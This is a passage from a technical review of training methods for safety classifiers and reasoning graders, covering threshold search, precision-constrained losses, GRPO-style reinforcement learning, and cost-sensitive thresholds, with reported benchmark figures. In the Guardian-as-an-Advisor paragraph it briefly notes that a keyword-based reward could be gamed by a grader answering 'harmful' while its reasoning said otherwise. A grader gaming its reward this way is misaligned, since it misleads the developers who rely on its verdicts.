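The likelihood scores are so low that the error-based methods' lead over them probably overstates the gain a developer would get over a well-tuned system. Comparing the two error-based methods with each other is more informative. Staged smoothing beat line search in all three languages, by 0.4 to 6.2 points, even though line search works on the true metric. Och had found that smoothing made almost no difference, so the advantage may come from the gradual sharpening, which helps the search avoid poor local minima.

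Line search can stop at a local minimum because it changes one weight at a time and stops when no single change helps, even if changing two weights together would. Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, gained 0.98 and 0.61 BLEU points on two test sets with a randomised search. They also gained significantly from regularising the error count to guard against overfitting.

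*Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* finds the best possible weights for a given set of candidate translations by breaking the problem into linear programs. The exact method's running time grows moderately with the number of candidates and weights but exponentially with the number of sentences. To tune on about a thousand sentences, the method has to search only promising regions or discard unlikely options along the way, so it no longer guarantees the best weights. This approximate version still improved on Och's algorithm. He and Little's exact method instead has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

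Line search is practical for a safety classifier when there are few numbers to set, such as a single threshold or the weights for combining the scores of half a dozen existing classifiers. It could also train the last layer of a classifier with 768 features on 100,000 labelled prompts. One round would take 768 sweeps, each sorting 100,000 flip points, and an ordinary computer could finish it in minutes. The result might not have the lowest possible error count.

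This method is impractical for training a whole language model for two reasons. A model with billions of weights would need billions of sweeps per round, each over the full dataset. Also, the scores change linearly only with weights in the last layer. They change nonlinearly with weights deeper in the network, so an item may flip several times and no simple formula gives the flip points. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit for derivative-free methods in general. They can handle losses that gradient descent can't, but they need a lot of computation and may scale poorly to many dimensions. They remain useful for small searches, including over the wording of a grader's prompt.

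### Targets that are not sums over examples

An operator may want a filter that catches as much harm as possible while at least 90% of what it flags is harmful. This goal, called recall at a fixed precision, is harder to train for than a low error count. The error count is a sum over examples, so an estimate from a random batch is right on average. Precision is a ratio, so the effect of one error depends on all the other verdicts. One more false alarm lowers precision from 90% to 89.1% if the filter has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, but to 81.8% if it has 9 hits and 1 false alarm.

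A developer could train for accuracy and then move the threshold until the classifier meets the target, but this can miss a better classifier. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the most accurate straight boundary is right 90% of the time, but has only 50% precision when its threshold is moved to reach 95% recall. A boundary at a different angle has about 65% precision at the same recall, which means about 51 false alarms instead of 95 for every 95 hits. Moving the threshold shifts a boundary without turning it, so it could not have produced the better one.

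Their method starts by bounding hits and false alarms with smooth quantities. It uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, where the margin $m$ is now the distance of the score from the threshold. The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. Let $P$ be the number of harmful examples, $L^+$ the total hinge loss on them, and $L^-$ the total hinge loss on the acceptable examples. Then

$$\text{hits} \geq P - L^+ \qquad\qquad \text{false alarms} \leq L^-$$

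Precision is at least $\alpha$ when $(1-\alpha) \times \text{hits} \geq \alpha \times \text{false alarms}$. Putting the pessimistic bounds into this condition gives a stricter one that gradient descent can work with:

$$(1-\alpha)(P - L^+) \geq \alpha L^-$$

Any classifier that satisfies it also meets the precision target on the training data. Maximising recall now means making $L^+$ as small as possible without breaking the condition. Eban and colleagues enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a number that acts as a price for breaking it:

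$$\min_{\text{weights, threshold}} \; \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \;\; L^+ + \lambda\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}L^- + L^+ - P\right)$$

Training alternates between two small steps. The first adjusts the weights and the threshold to reduce the whole expression. The second changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the bracket, which is positive when the classifier violates the condition and negative when it meets the condition with a margin. The penalty $\lambda$ therefore rises until the classifier meets the condition, and falls when there is a margin.

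While $\lambda$ stays fixed, this is ordinary cost-weighted training, in which a harmful example counts

$$\frac{(1+\lambda)(1-\alpha)}{\lambda\alpha}$$

times as much as an acceptable one. For a precision target of 90%, the ratio is 1.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 0.22 when $\lambda$ is 1, and it approaches one ninth as the price rises further. The developer no longer has to guess how many false alarms a miss is worth. Choosing the precision target is enough, and training finds the weighting that goes with it.

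The bounds can be loose. Suppose nine of ten harmful outputs are classified correctly with zero hinge loss, and the tenth has a margin of −5 and therefore a hinge loss of 6. The classifier has nine hits, but the lower bound on hits is only four. At a 90% target, nine hits would permit one false alarm, while the stricter condition allows less than half of one. A single mislabelled example can have this effect, so the method is sensitive to outliers in a way that the error count is not. The method also works with bounded losses, but it then loses its guarantee of convergence, which covers only convex problems and not neural networks.

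### What the bounds gained

Most experiments by Eban and colleagues target the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The method approximates this area with a few precision targets, each with its own threshold and multiplier. Using 5, 10 or 20 targets made essentially no difference.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, sorted into ten classes, the area rose from 84.6% with cross-entropy to 94.2% with the paper's method. Training for recall at 95% precision instead gave a recall 36.6 percentage points higher than cross-entropy did. An older loss, which simply trains the model to rank positive examples above negative ones, reached the same area as the paper's method, and its recall at 95% precision was only 1.9 points lower. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from training the network to rank examples, and the precision target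 added little.

The gains were more modest in larger tests. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the area rose from 82.2% to 83.3% while accuracy fell by 0.4%. On JFT, an internal Google collection of over 300 million images, the team continued training an existing model for several days with each loss, and the area reached 48% with their method and 42% with the logistic loss.

### Letting the threshold follow the weights

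Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, do without the multiplier. For any given weights, some threshold produces the false-alarm rate that the operator wants, say 1%. So the weights determine the threshold, and training minimises misses over the weights alone.

Nobody can usually write down a formula for this threshold, but training needs only its slope. Let $M$ be the smoothed miss rate, $F$ the smoothed false-alarm rate, $\theta$ a weight and $t$ the threshold. If $F$ has to stay constant, then

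$$\frac{dt}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial F / \partial \theta}{\partial F / \partial t} \qquad\qquad \frac{dM}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial t} \cdot \frac{dt}{d\theta}$$

Suppose that, at the current threshold, increasing a weight lowers the miss rate by 0.5 per unit and raises the false-alarm rate by 0.2 per unit, to first order. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate by 0.1 per unit and raises the miss rate by 0.3 per unit. To keep the false-alarm rate fixed, the threshold has to rise two units for each unit of weight, which adds 0.6 to the change in the miss rate and makes the total −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. Increasing the weight therefore raises the miss rate once the threshold is adjusted to hold false alarms fixed, so training avoids it.

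These slopes are accurate only for small changes, so the threshold slowly drifts from its correct value. The method periodically resets it to the value that gives exactly the target rate on recent data, using real counts rather than smoothed ones.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, by training a small network to detect attributes such as smiling or black hair. They compared the method with cross-entropy and with a newer version of the multiplier method, which uses smooth bounds to adjust the weights and real rates to adjust the multiplier. The miss rates below are averages over the six attributes in their main results.

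| False-alarm rate | Cross-entropy | Multiplier method | Threshold as a function of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| 2% | 39.6% | 36.3% | 34.4% |
| 5% | 24.4% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The new method had the fewest misses in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The cross-entropy baseline was fair in an important respect, because the team selected the cross-entropy models by their miss rate at the target rather than by their cross-entropy. But the team tuned an extra setting for each of the other two methods and kept the learning rate for cross-entropy fixed, which may account for part of the gap.

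The multiplier method was less stable in a related test, where the aim was to rank images well across all false-alarm rates up to 5%. On the smiling attribute, it scored 65.0 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for cross-entropy and 84.8 for the new method.

Both methods helped most when positive examples were rare, as harmful outputs usually are. Kumar and colleagues trained linear models on five smaller datasets to maximise precision at recall levels above 95%. On the dataset with 4% positives, the score was 15.1 with cross-entropy, 20.5 with the multiplier method and 23.0 with the new one. On the three datasets with at least 24% positives, the scores differed by 2 points or less. On the smallest dataset, with 1,994 examples, there was no gain on test data, although the new method did better on the training data.

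Very strict false-alarm limits would be harder to train for. The CelebA tests used batches of 512 images, so at a 1% false-alarm rate each batch would contain at most about five false alarms. At 0.05%, the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its two-stage filter, most batches would contain none. Each threshold reset used ten batches, which would contain only two or three false alarms at that rate, too few to set a threshold reliably. A developer could pool many more examples for each reset, but the slopes used between resets would still depend on the few acceptable items that score near the threshold.

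### The methods side by side

| Method | Stand-in for the count or rate | Best suited to | Main risks | Gain over the usual surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid smoothing | A smooth curve for each step | Models that learn by gradient descent | Badly wrong items lose their influence; local minima | About 10% fewer training errors in Nguyen and Sanner, but little on clean held-out data |
| Line search | None: it uses the real count, one direction at a time | A threshold or a few weights | Stops when no single change helps; ties | 5 to 21 BLEU points in Smith and Eisner, over a weak baseline |
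| Bounds and a multiplier | Hinge-loss bounds on hits and false alarms | Large networks with a precision or recall target | Outliers loosen the bounds; unstable training | Area under the precision-recall curve up from 42% to 48% on JFT in Eban and colleagues |
| Threshold as a function of the weights | Smoothed rates, with regular resets to real ones | Networks with a false-alarm limit | Too few false alarms per batch at strict limits | Misses down from 50.3% to 44.6% at 1% false alarms in Kumar and colleagues |

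## Rewarding a reasoning grader for agreeing with the label

Smoothing and line search both work on a score that a model computes directly. Many graders now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and no simple formula connects their weights to that verdict. Reinforcement learning can still train them. The grader judges a labelled example and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the grader more likely to produce the texts that earned a reward.

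### How sampling supplies the missing gradient

In the earlier example, raising a harmful output's score from 0.31 to 0.312 left the error count unchanged. Suppose the classifier has no threshold and instead draws its verdict at random, flagging this output 31% of the time. Its expected reward on the output is then 0.31, and raising the score to 0.312 raises the expected reward to 0.312, so the expected reward has a slope that training can use. The average expected reward over a dataset equals one minus the expected error rate.

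A reasoning grader draws its whole text this way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $\tau$ be a complete text, with reasoning and verdict, let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a grader with weights $\theta$ writes it, and let $R(\tau)$ be its reward. The expected reward on one example is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

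$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The second step holds because the slope of a quantity's logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity. The last expression is an average, so a few sampled texts give an unbiased estimate of it without a sum over every possible text, which would be infeasible. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which ordinary fine-tuning already computes. In effect, the developer fine-tunes the grader on texts the grader wrote and weights each one by its reward.

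Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this plain version, called REINFORCE, maximises the average probability of a right answer. They also point out that it can't make progress on a question the model never gets right.

If a grader gives its verdict without reasoning, training it doesn't require sampling, because the model already computes the probability of each verdict and gradient descent can directly increase the probability of the right one. Reinforcement learning should therefore help most when the grader reasons before giving its verdict. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a safety model's accuracy most when the model explained before classifying, and brought no decisive gain when it classified first.

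The expected error rate also differs from the error count of the finished grader. If a grader flags a harmful output in 60% of samples, a majority vote over many samples gets it right, but the grader's expected reward is only 0.6. Training therefore keeps pushing the grader towards certainty, even on items where people disagree.

### One group of eight samples

Most recent work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The grader judges the same example several times, and training weights each text it writes by its advantage, which is the text's reward minus the group's average. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts always sum to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy. The group average isn't quite a constant, since it includes the text's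 own reward, but with eight samples this only shrinks the expected gradient by an eighth.

Suppose a grader judges one harmful output eight times and flags it six times. The average reward is 0.75, so each of the six correct judgments has an advantage of +0.25 and each of the two incorrect ones has an advantage of −0.75. Training makes each correct judgment somewhat more likely and each incorrect one much less likely.

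If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the grader learns nothing from the group. This becomes common as a grader improves. A grader that is right 95% of the time on an item gets all eight verdicts right in 66% of groups. It is also common on items that a grader nearly always gets wrong. If each verdict has a 1% chance of being right, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups.

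Some developers discard these uniform groups. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained graders that give scores, which correlated with the reference scores at 0.672 when they kept only mixed groups and 0.655 when they kept all groups. But *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this selection distorts the advantages. If a grader is right about an item 10% of the time, a right verdict should get an advantage of 0.9. In a group of eight with at least one right verdict, the average reward is at least 0.125, so the advantage is at most 0.875. Right verdicts on hard items therefore get too little credit.

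### Where GRPO departs from the error rate

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group with six right verdicts, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. Davis and Recht show that this division changes what training maximises. If $p$ is the probability of a right verdict, plain REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximises roughly the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Repeated sampling that keeps only right verdicts and weights them equally maximises $\log p$, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy when there is one right verdict.

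The table shows how strongly each goal pulls on the raw score of a grader that gives its verdict without reasoning. (The GRPO column uses $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, the scale on which the standard deviation cancels exactly.)

| Probability of the right verdict | REINFORCE | GRPO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

GRPO lies between the error rate and cross-entropy in how much influence it gives a wrong label. If the label on the last row is a mistake, that item has a twenty-fifth of the influence of a borderline item under REINFORCE, a fifth under GRPO and twice the influence under cross-entropy. GRPO therefore loses some of the protection against bad labels that is one reason to use the error count. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these goals to plain $p$, though they expect the best choice to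 vary by task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that REINFORCE and GRPO have the same end point, with every item solved, but concentrate on different items during training.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) writes out the rest of the standard objective. For a text with advantage $A$, it is

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

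$\rho$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability when the grader wrote it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a right text once it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was written. This clipping prevents large jumps when the developer uses the same samples for several updates. The KL term penalises the grader for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Clipping and the KL term make training more stable but don't measure the error rate.

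Many implementations also divide by the length of the text, so a wrong verdict after 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets half the penalty per token of one after 500. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may explain part of the growth in response length during training. The paper's variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation.

### Making a miss cost more

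The reward can penalise one kind of error more than another. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the grader receives −10 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct verdict. The expected reward is then the negative of the expected weighted error, where a miss has weight 10 and a false alarm has weight 1.

Standard GRPO cancels these weights because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the samples in a group judge the same item, so their errors are either all misses or all false alarms, and the weight scales the advantages and the standard deviation equally. If the penalty for a miss is 10 and a group has six catches and two misses, the average reward is −2.5 and the advantages are +2.5 and −7.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, 4.33, gives +0.58 and −1.73, the same as with equal penalties. A penalty of 100 would give the same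 result.

Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. Another solution divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains both harmful and acceptable items. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which covers classifiers for medication safety, does this with groups of eight. Its reward penalises missed unsafe cases most heavily and has a separate penalty for false flags. As one would expect from these weights, the resulting models had the highest recall on unsafe cases, while a different training method had the highest accuracy.

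### J1: a judge trained on generated preferences

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges to compare two answers to the same question. They used 22,000 pairs of answers, none labelled by a person. For 17,000 pairs, a language model answered a real user's question and a distorted version of it, and the answer to the distorted version counted as the worse one. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse answer had a wrong result.

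The judge reasons in writing, names the better answer and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Training used GRPO with five samples per prompt, starting from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, is a good comparison because it learned from the same pairs through two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the developer collects reasoning texts in advance and trains the model to prefer those that led to right verdicts over those that led to wrong ones.

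| Accuracy (%) | Llama 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 54.7 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
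| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the answers in both orders. J1 beat EvalPlanner in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 3 to 12 points at the smaller size and by less than 4 at the larger one. Whitehouse and colleagues chose their final models by RewardBench accuracy, so RewardBench isn't an independent test of them. On its safety questions, the small J1 scored 85.6% and the small EvalPlanner 83.4%, while the large versions were nearly equal, at 91.9% and 91.7%. The untrained models scored 64.4% and 77.6%, so EvalPlanner's offline training achieved most of the same improvement.

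The first row matters most for agreement with people, because it consists of 10,200 human preferences. The large J1 gained only 0.4 points over the untrained model on that row, compared with 7.2 points on questions with a checkable answer. Training on generated labels seems to have made the large model better at recognising correct answers without bringing its judgements much closer to human preferences.

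The team also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, GRPO's normalisation produces the same advantages whatever the two reward values are, so these differences may be mostly chance. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so a 6.3-point drop is 13 pairs. Some of the smaller gaps between J1 and EvalPlanner could also be chance.

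### Judging one answer at a time

A judge that compares two answers often changes its verdict when the answers swap places. The small J1 judge did so on 36.8% of the PPE pairs with checkable answers. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which is closer to a safety grader because it scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. They still needed only the pairs, because the judge scored both answers separately and earned a reward of 1 if the better one got the higher score. On the same PPE questions, the small pointwise judge was right 53.8% of the time, while the small pairwise judge was right in both orders 39.1% of the time, or 43.9% with the stricter reward. At the larger size, the figures were 65.0% for the pointwise judge and 61.2% for the pairwise one.

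The weakness of the pointwise version is that it can give two answers the same score. When the large pointwise judge scored each answer once, it was only 50.6% accurate on the human preferences, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised its accuracy to 65.1% but took 32 times as much compute.

### Judges trained for safety

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues used the same method to train a judge of safety and text quality in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, which Meta first released in January 2026. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and drew 16 samples per prompt. They preferred GRPO to ordinary fine-tuning because it needs only final labels, not examples of good reasoning.

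A larger Llama model generated these labels. For safety, it judged each passage of web text eight times, and the team kept only passages on which all eight verdicts agreed. This gave 3,192 training examples and 512 for validation. For quality, the larger model made a worse version of a passage, and the judge had to pick the original. This gave 75,432 training examples.

On validation data, the judge's score rose from near chance to above 90% on both tasks. The safety reward levelled off at 0.94 after about 100 of the 500 training steps, while quality kept improving to the end. These figures measure agreement with another model, and the unanimity rule removed the borderline passages, where a safety judge is most likely to make mistakes, so the 94% safety score is weak evidence about the error rate on real traffic. When the team used judges to train another model for quality, a prompted 120-billion-parameter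 model worked better than the trained judge, although the larger model also did the final scoring.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which learned from expert verdicts, is the clearest case of this training with human labels. OpenAI compares it with other reasoning models but not with the same model trained on cross-entropy, so the benefit of the reward is unknown. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, its public model of the same type. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches.

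*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) gives one reason to add reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning. Heavy fine-tuning made its safety model flag harmless inputs more often. Its developers then used GRPO with a yes-or-no reward from a language model that compared each output with the reference. They rejected a simpler reward based on keyword matching, because a model could score highly by answering "harmful" while its explanation supported the opposite answer. *RSafe* (2025) rewards its safety model for the label and the output format but not for the reasoning.

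### Labels that are scores on a scale

Some graders rate severity or quality from 1 to 5. If the label is 5, a 0-1 reward gives a verdict of 4 the same score as a verdict of 1. REAL replaces this reward with one based on squared error.

The grader writes its reasoning $c$ and then assigns a probability to each possible score $k$. Zhang and colleagues take the average of the scores under these probabilities, $\hat{y} = \sum_k k\,\pi_\theta(k \mid x, c)$, and define the reward as

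$$r = -(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$$

where $x$ is the item and $y^*$ is the label. The last term is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Suppose the label is 5. After one line of reasoning, the grader gives 80% to a score of 5 and 20% to 4, so the average is 4.8 and the squared error is 0.04. After another, it gives 60% to 5 and 40% to 1, for an average of 3.4 and a squared error of 2.56. The most likely score is 5 both times, so a 0-1 reward on that score couldn't separate them.

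This reward depends on the weights, which the earlier derivation ruled out, so the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla r\right]$$

The first term makes reasoning that led to good scores more likely, as before. The second corrects the score itself by ordinary gradient descent, because the label provides the correct score.

The training data was Feedback Collection, about 100,000 examples with scores that a language model generated. The table shows the average correlation with reference scores on four benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

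| Training method | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on squared error | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0-1 reward | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| REAL | 67.9 | 67.0 |

All of REAL's advantage over the 0-1 reward came from the three benchmarks that differed from the training data. On the fourth benchmark, the 0-1 reward did slightly better with both models. The reference scores for those three benchmarks are averages of ratings by people or by GPT-4, so part of the gain is agreement with GPT-4.

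When Zhang and colleagues applied squared error to the single most likely score, the Mistral result was 63.4, barely above fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, many of the sampled texts already led to the right score, so they earned identical rewards. The improvement depended on using the grader's probabilities, which gives some reason to doubt the view that only the final verdict should count.

### Credit for parts of the reasoning

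A reward based on the verdict gives every token in the grader's output the same credit. A grader may choose an irrelevant criterion, reach the right verdict by luck, and become more likely to use that criterion again. These errors in credit should average out over many samples, but slowly.

One remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that can search for evidence, and gave it extra reward for choosing suitable tools, but only when its final verdict was right. To generate the labels, a model answered each question with and without a source document, and the answer written with the document counted as better. On test questions of the same type, the judge was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a judge without tools that was further trained on the same 27,000 pairs. On two outside benchmarks it averaged 78.5%,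 about the same as the 78.1% for an existing judge without tools.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used human labels that came with a sentence or two from the annotator explaining the choice. They ran the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and two answers, and writes a judgement. The teacher also receives the annotator's explanation, and gives its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token.

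The explanation makes the teacher more certain at some positions and less certain at others. In one example, the annotator wrote "correctly includes", and the teacher put 97% on "Correctness" as the next criterion. In another, a student judging a story put 83% on "Originality", while the teacher, whose input included a remark about verifiable facts, spread its probability over several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspected that training on the positions where the teacher became more certain leads the student to memorise particular words. They ranked the positions in each text by how much the explanation reduced uncertainty, dropped the top 70%, and trained on the rest.

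They compared this method with Dr. GRPO and a 0-1 reward on the same data, using Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Accuracy (%) | Verdict reward, 4B | Self-distillation, 4B | Verdict reward, 30B | Self-distillation, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 68.9 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 86.3 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 84.2 |
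| Safety (RM-Bench) | 90.9 | 91.0 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 76.1 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 82.5 |

Self-distillation did best in areas such as chat, where the choice of criterion matters, and slightly worse in mathematics, where the criterion is obvious. On safety in RewardBench 2, it was 5 points better with the small model but 4 points worse with the large one. With the large model, the overall gain also depended on which positions the team dropped. Training on all positions gave an average of 80.2%, no better than the verdict reward, while dropping 30% of them gave 80.6% and dropping 50% gave 80.7%. The team compared these fractions on the same two benchmarks used for the main results, so part of the lead at 70% may be luck.

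In self-distillation, the label influences training only through the annotator's explanation, and the loss does not count wrong verdicts. The resulting judges still made fewer errors overall than judges rewarded for matching the label. A developer who has annotators' written reasons but trains only on their verdicts is discarding useful information.

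## The case for estimating probabilities first and setting the threshold afterwards

The relative seriousness of a classifier's errors can change after training. An operator may decide after an incident that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, or may want one setting for a children's app and another for security researchers. If the classifier estimates the probability of harm, the operator only has to move the threshold. The operator may have to retrain a classifier that was trained to minimise an error count with fixed weights, because that count depends only on which side of one threshold the classifier puts each item.

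### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, given what the classifier can see. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{fa}}$. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_{\text{fa}} \leq p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

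$$p \geq t^* = \frac{c_{\text{fa}}}{c_{\text{fa}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.8.

In the earlier example, two equally common kinds of prompt are harmful 60% and 95% of the time. A model trained on the error count can treat them alike, but at a threshold of 0.8 the first kind should pass and the second should not. With a penalty of 1 for a miss and 4 for a false alarm, a model that separates the two kinds has an average penalty of 0.40 per prompt. A model that can't separate them does best by passing everything, which gives an average penalty of 0.78.

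Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, covers the general case, in which right verdicts can have costs too:

$$t^* = \frac{c_{\text{fa}} - c_{\text{pass}}}{(c_{\text{fa}} - c_{\text{pass}}) + (c_{\text{miss}} - c_{\text{hit}})}$$

Suppose the first stage of a two-stage filter sends everything it flags to a second stage that makes no mistakes. Each check has a loss of 1 and each miss has a loss of 50. A flag has a loss of 1 whether or not it is right, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 50 − 1), or 0.02. The losses for the four possible outcomes affect the verdicts only through this threshold.

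Elkan advises training on the data as it comes, then using the estimated probabilities to work out the best decisions. He expected the usual alternative, rebalancing the training set, to have little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, but he examined only those two types of model and not neural networks.

A probability can also be corrected if harm becomes more or less common. Let $b$ be the harmful share of the training data and $b'$ the share in use. If harmful items and acceptable items each look the same as before, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

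$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

When a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and acceptable items but used where 1% of items are harmful, an item it scores at 0.9 has only an 8.3% probability of being harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that item should narrowly pass. The right threshold on the classifier's own scale is 0.91, but a developer who forgot to correct for the change in base rate would set it at 0.09.

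Some moderation services already separate scores from decisions. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) describes services that score content for features such as weapons, violence or the presence of children, and let each platform combine the scores under its own policy. When its policy changes, a platform changes its rule and thresholds without relabelling data or retraining a model. But the scores are often uncalibrated, so 0.42 might be high for one feature and low for another. Son and colleagues therefore search for thresholds on labelled examples, which takes a few seconds, instead of calculating them from how serious each kind of error is. The search only needs scores that rank items well. It still counts errors against the labels, but only to set a few thresholds.

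### When a surrogate loss also minimises errors

A classifier with good probabilities makes good decisions at every threshold, but training on cross-entropy may not produce good probabilities. The main theoretical support comes from *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), which defines when a surrogate loss is classification-calibrated. For any item whose probability of harm isn't one half, the lowest expected loss among scores on the wrong side of the boundary must be higher than the lowest among all scores.

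Cross-entropy passes this test. For an item that is harmful 70% of the time, the lowest expected cross-entropy is 0.611, at a score of 0.7. If the score has to be 0.5 or below, the lowest value is 0.693. A convex loss passes if its slope at zero is negative, the condition given earlier.

Bartlett and colleagues then prove that

$$\psi(R - R^*) \leq R_\phi - R_\phi^*$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's error rate and $R^*$ is the lowest error rate possible for any classifier. $R_\phi$ is the classifier's expected surrogate loss and $R_\phi^*$ is the lowest possible value of that loss. The function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate loss, and if the loss is classification-calibrated, $\psi$ is zero only at zero. So as $R_\phi$ approaches $R_\phi^*$, $R$ must approach $R^*$.

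For cross-entropy, $\psi(x)$ is at least $x^2/2$, which gives

$$R - R^* \leq \sqrt{2\,(R_\phi - R_\phi^*)}$$

If a classifier's cross-entropy is within 0.005 of the lowest possible value, its error rate is within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point, the cross-entropy has to be within 0.00005. These are worst-case bounds, and Bartlett and colleagues prove a tighter one for data with few items near the decision boundary.

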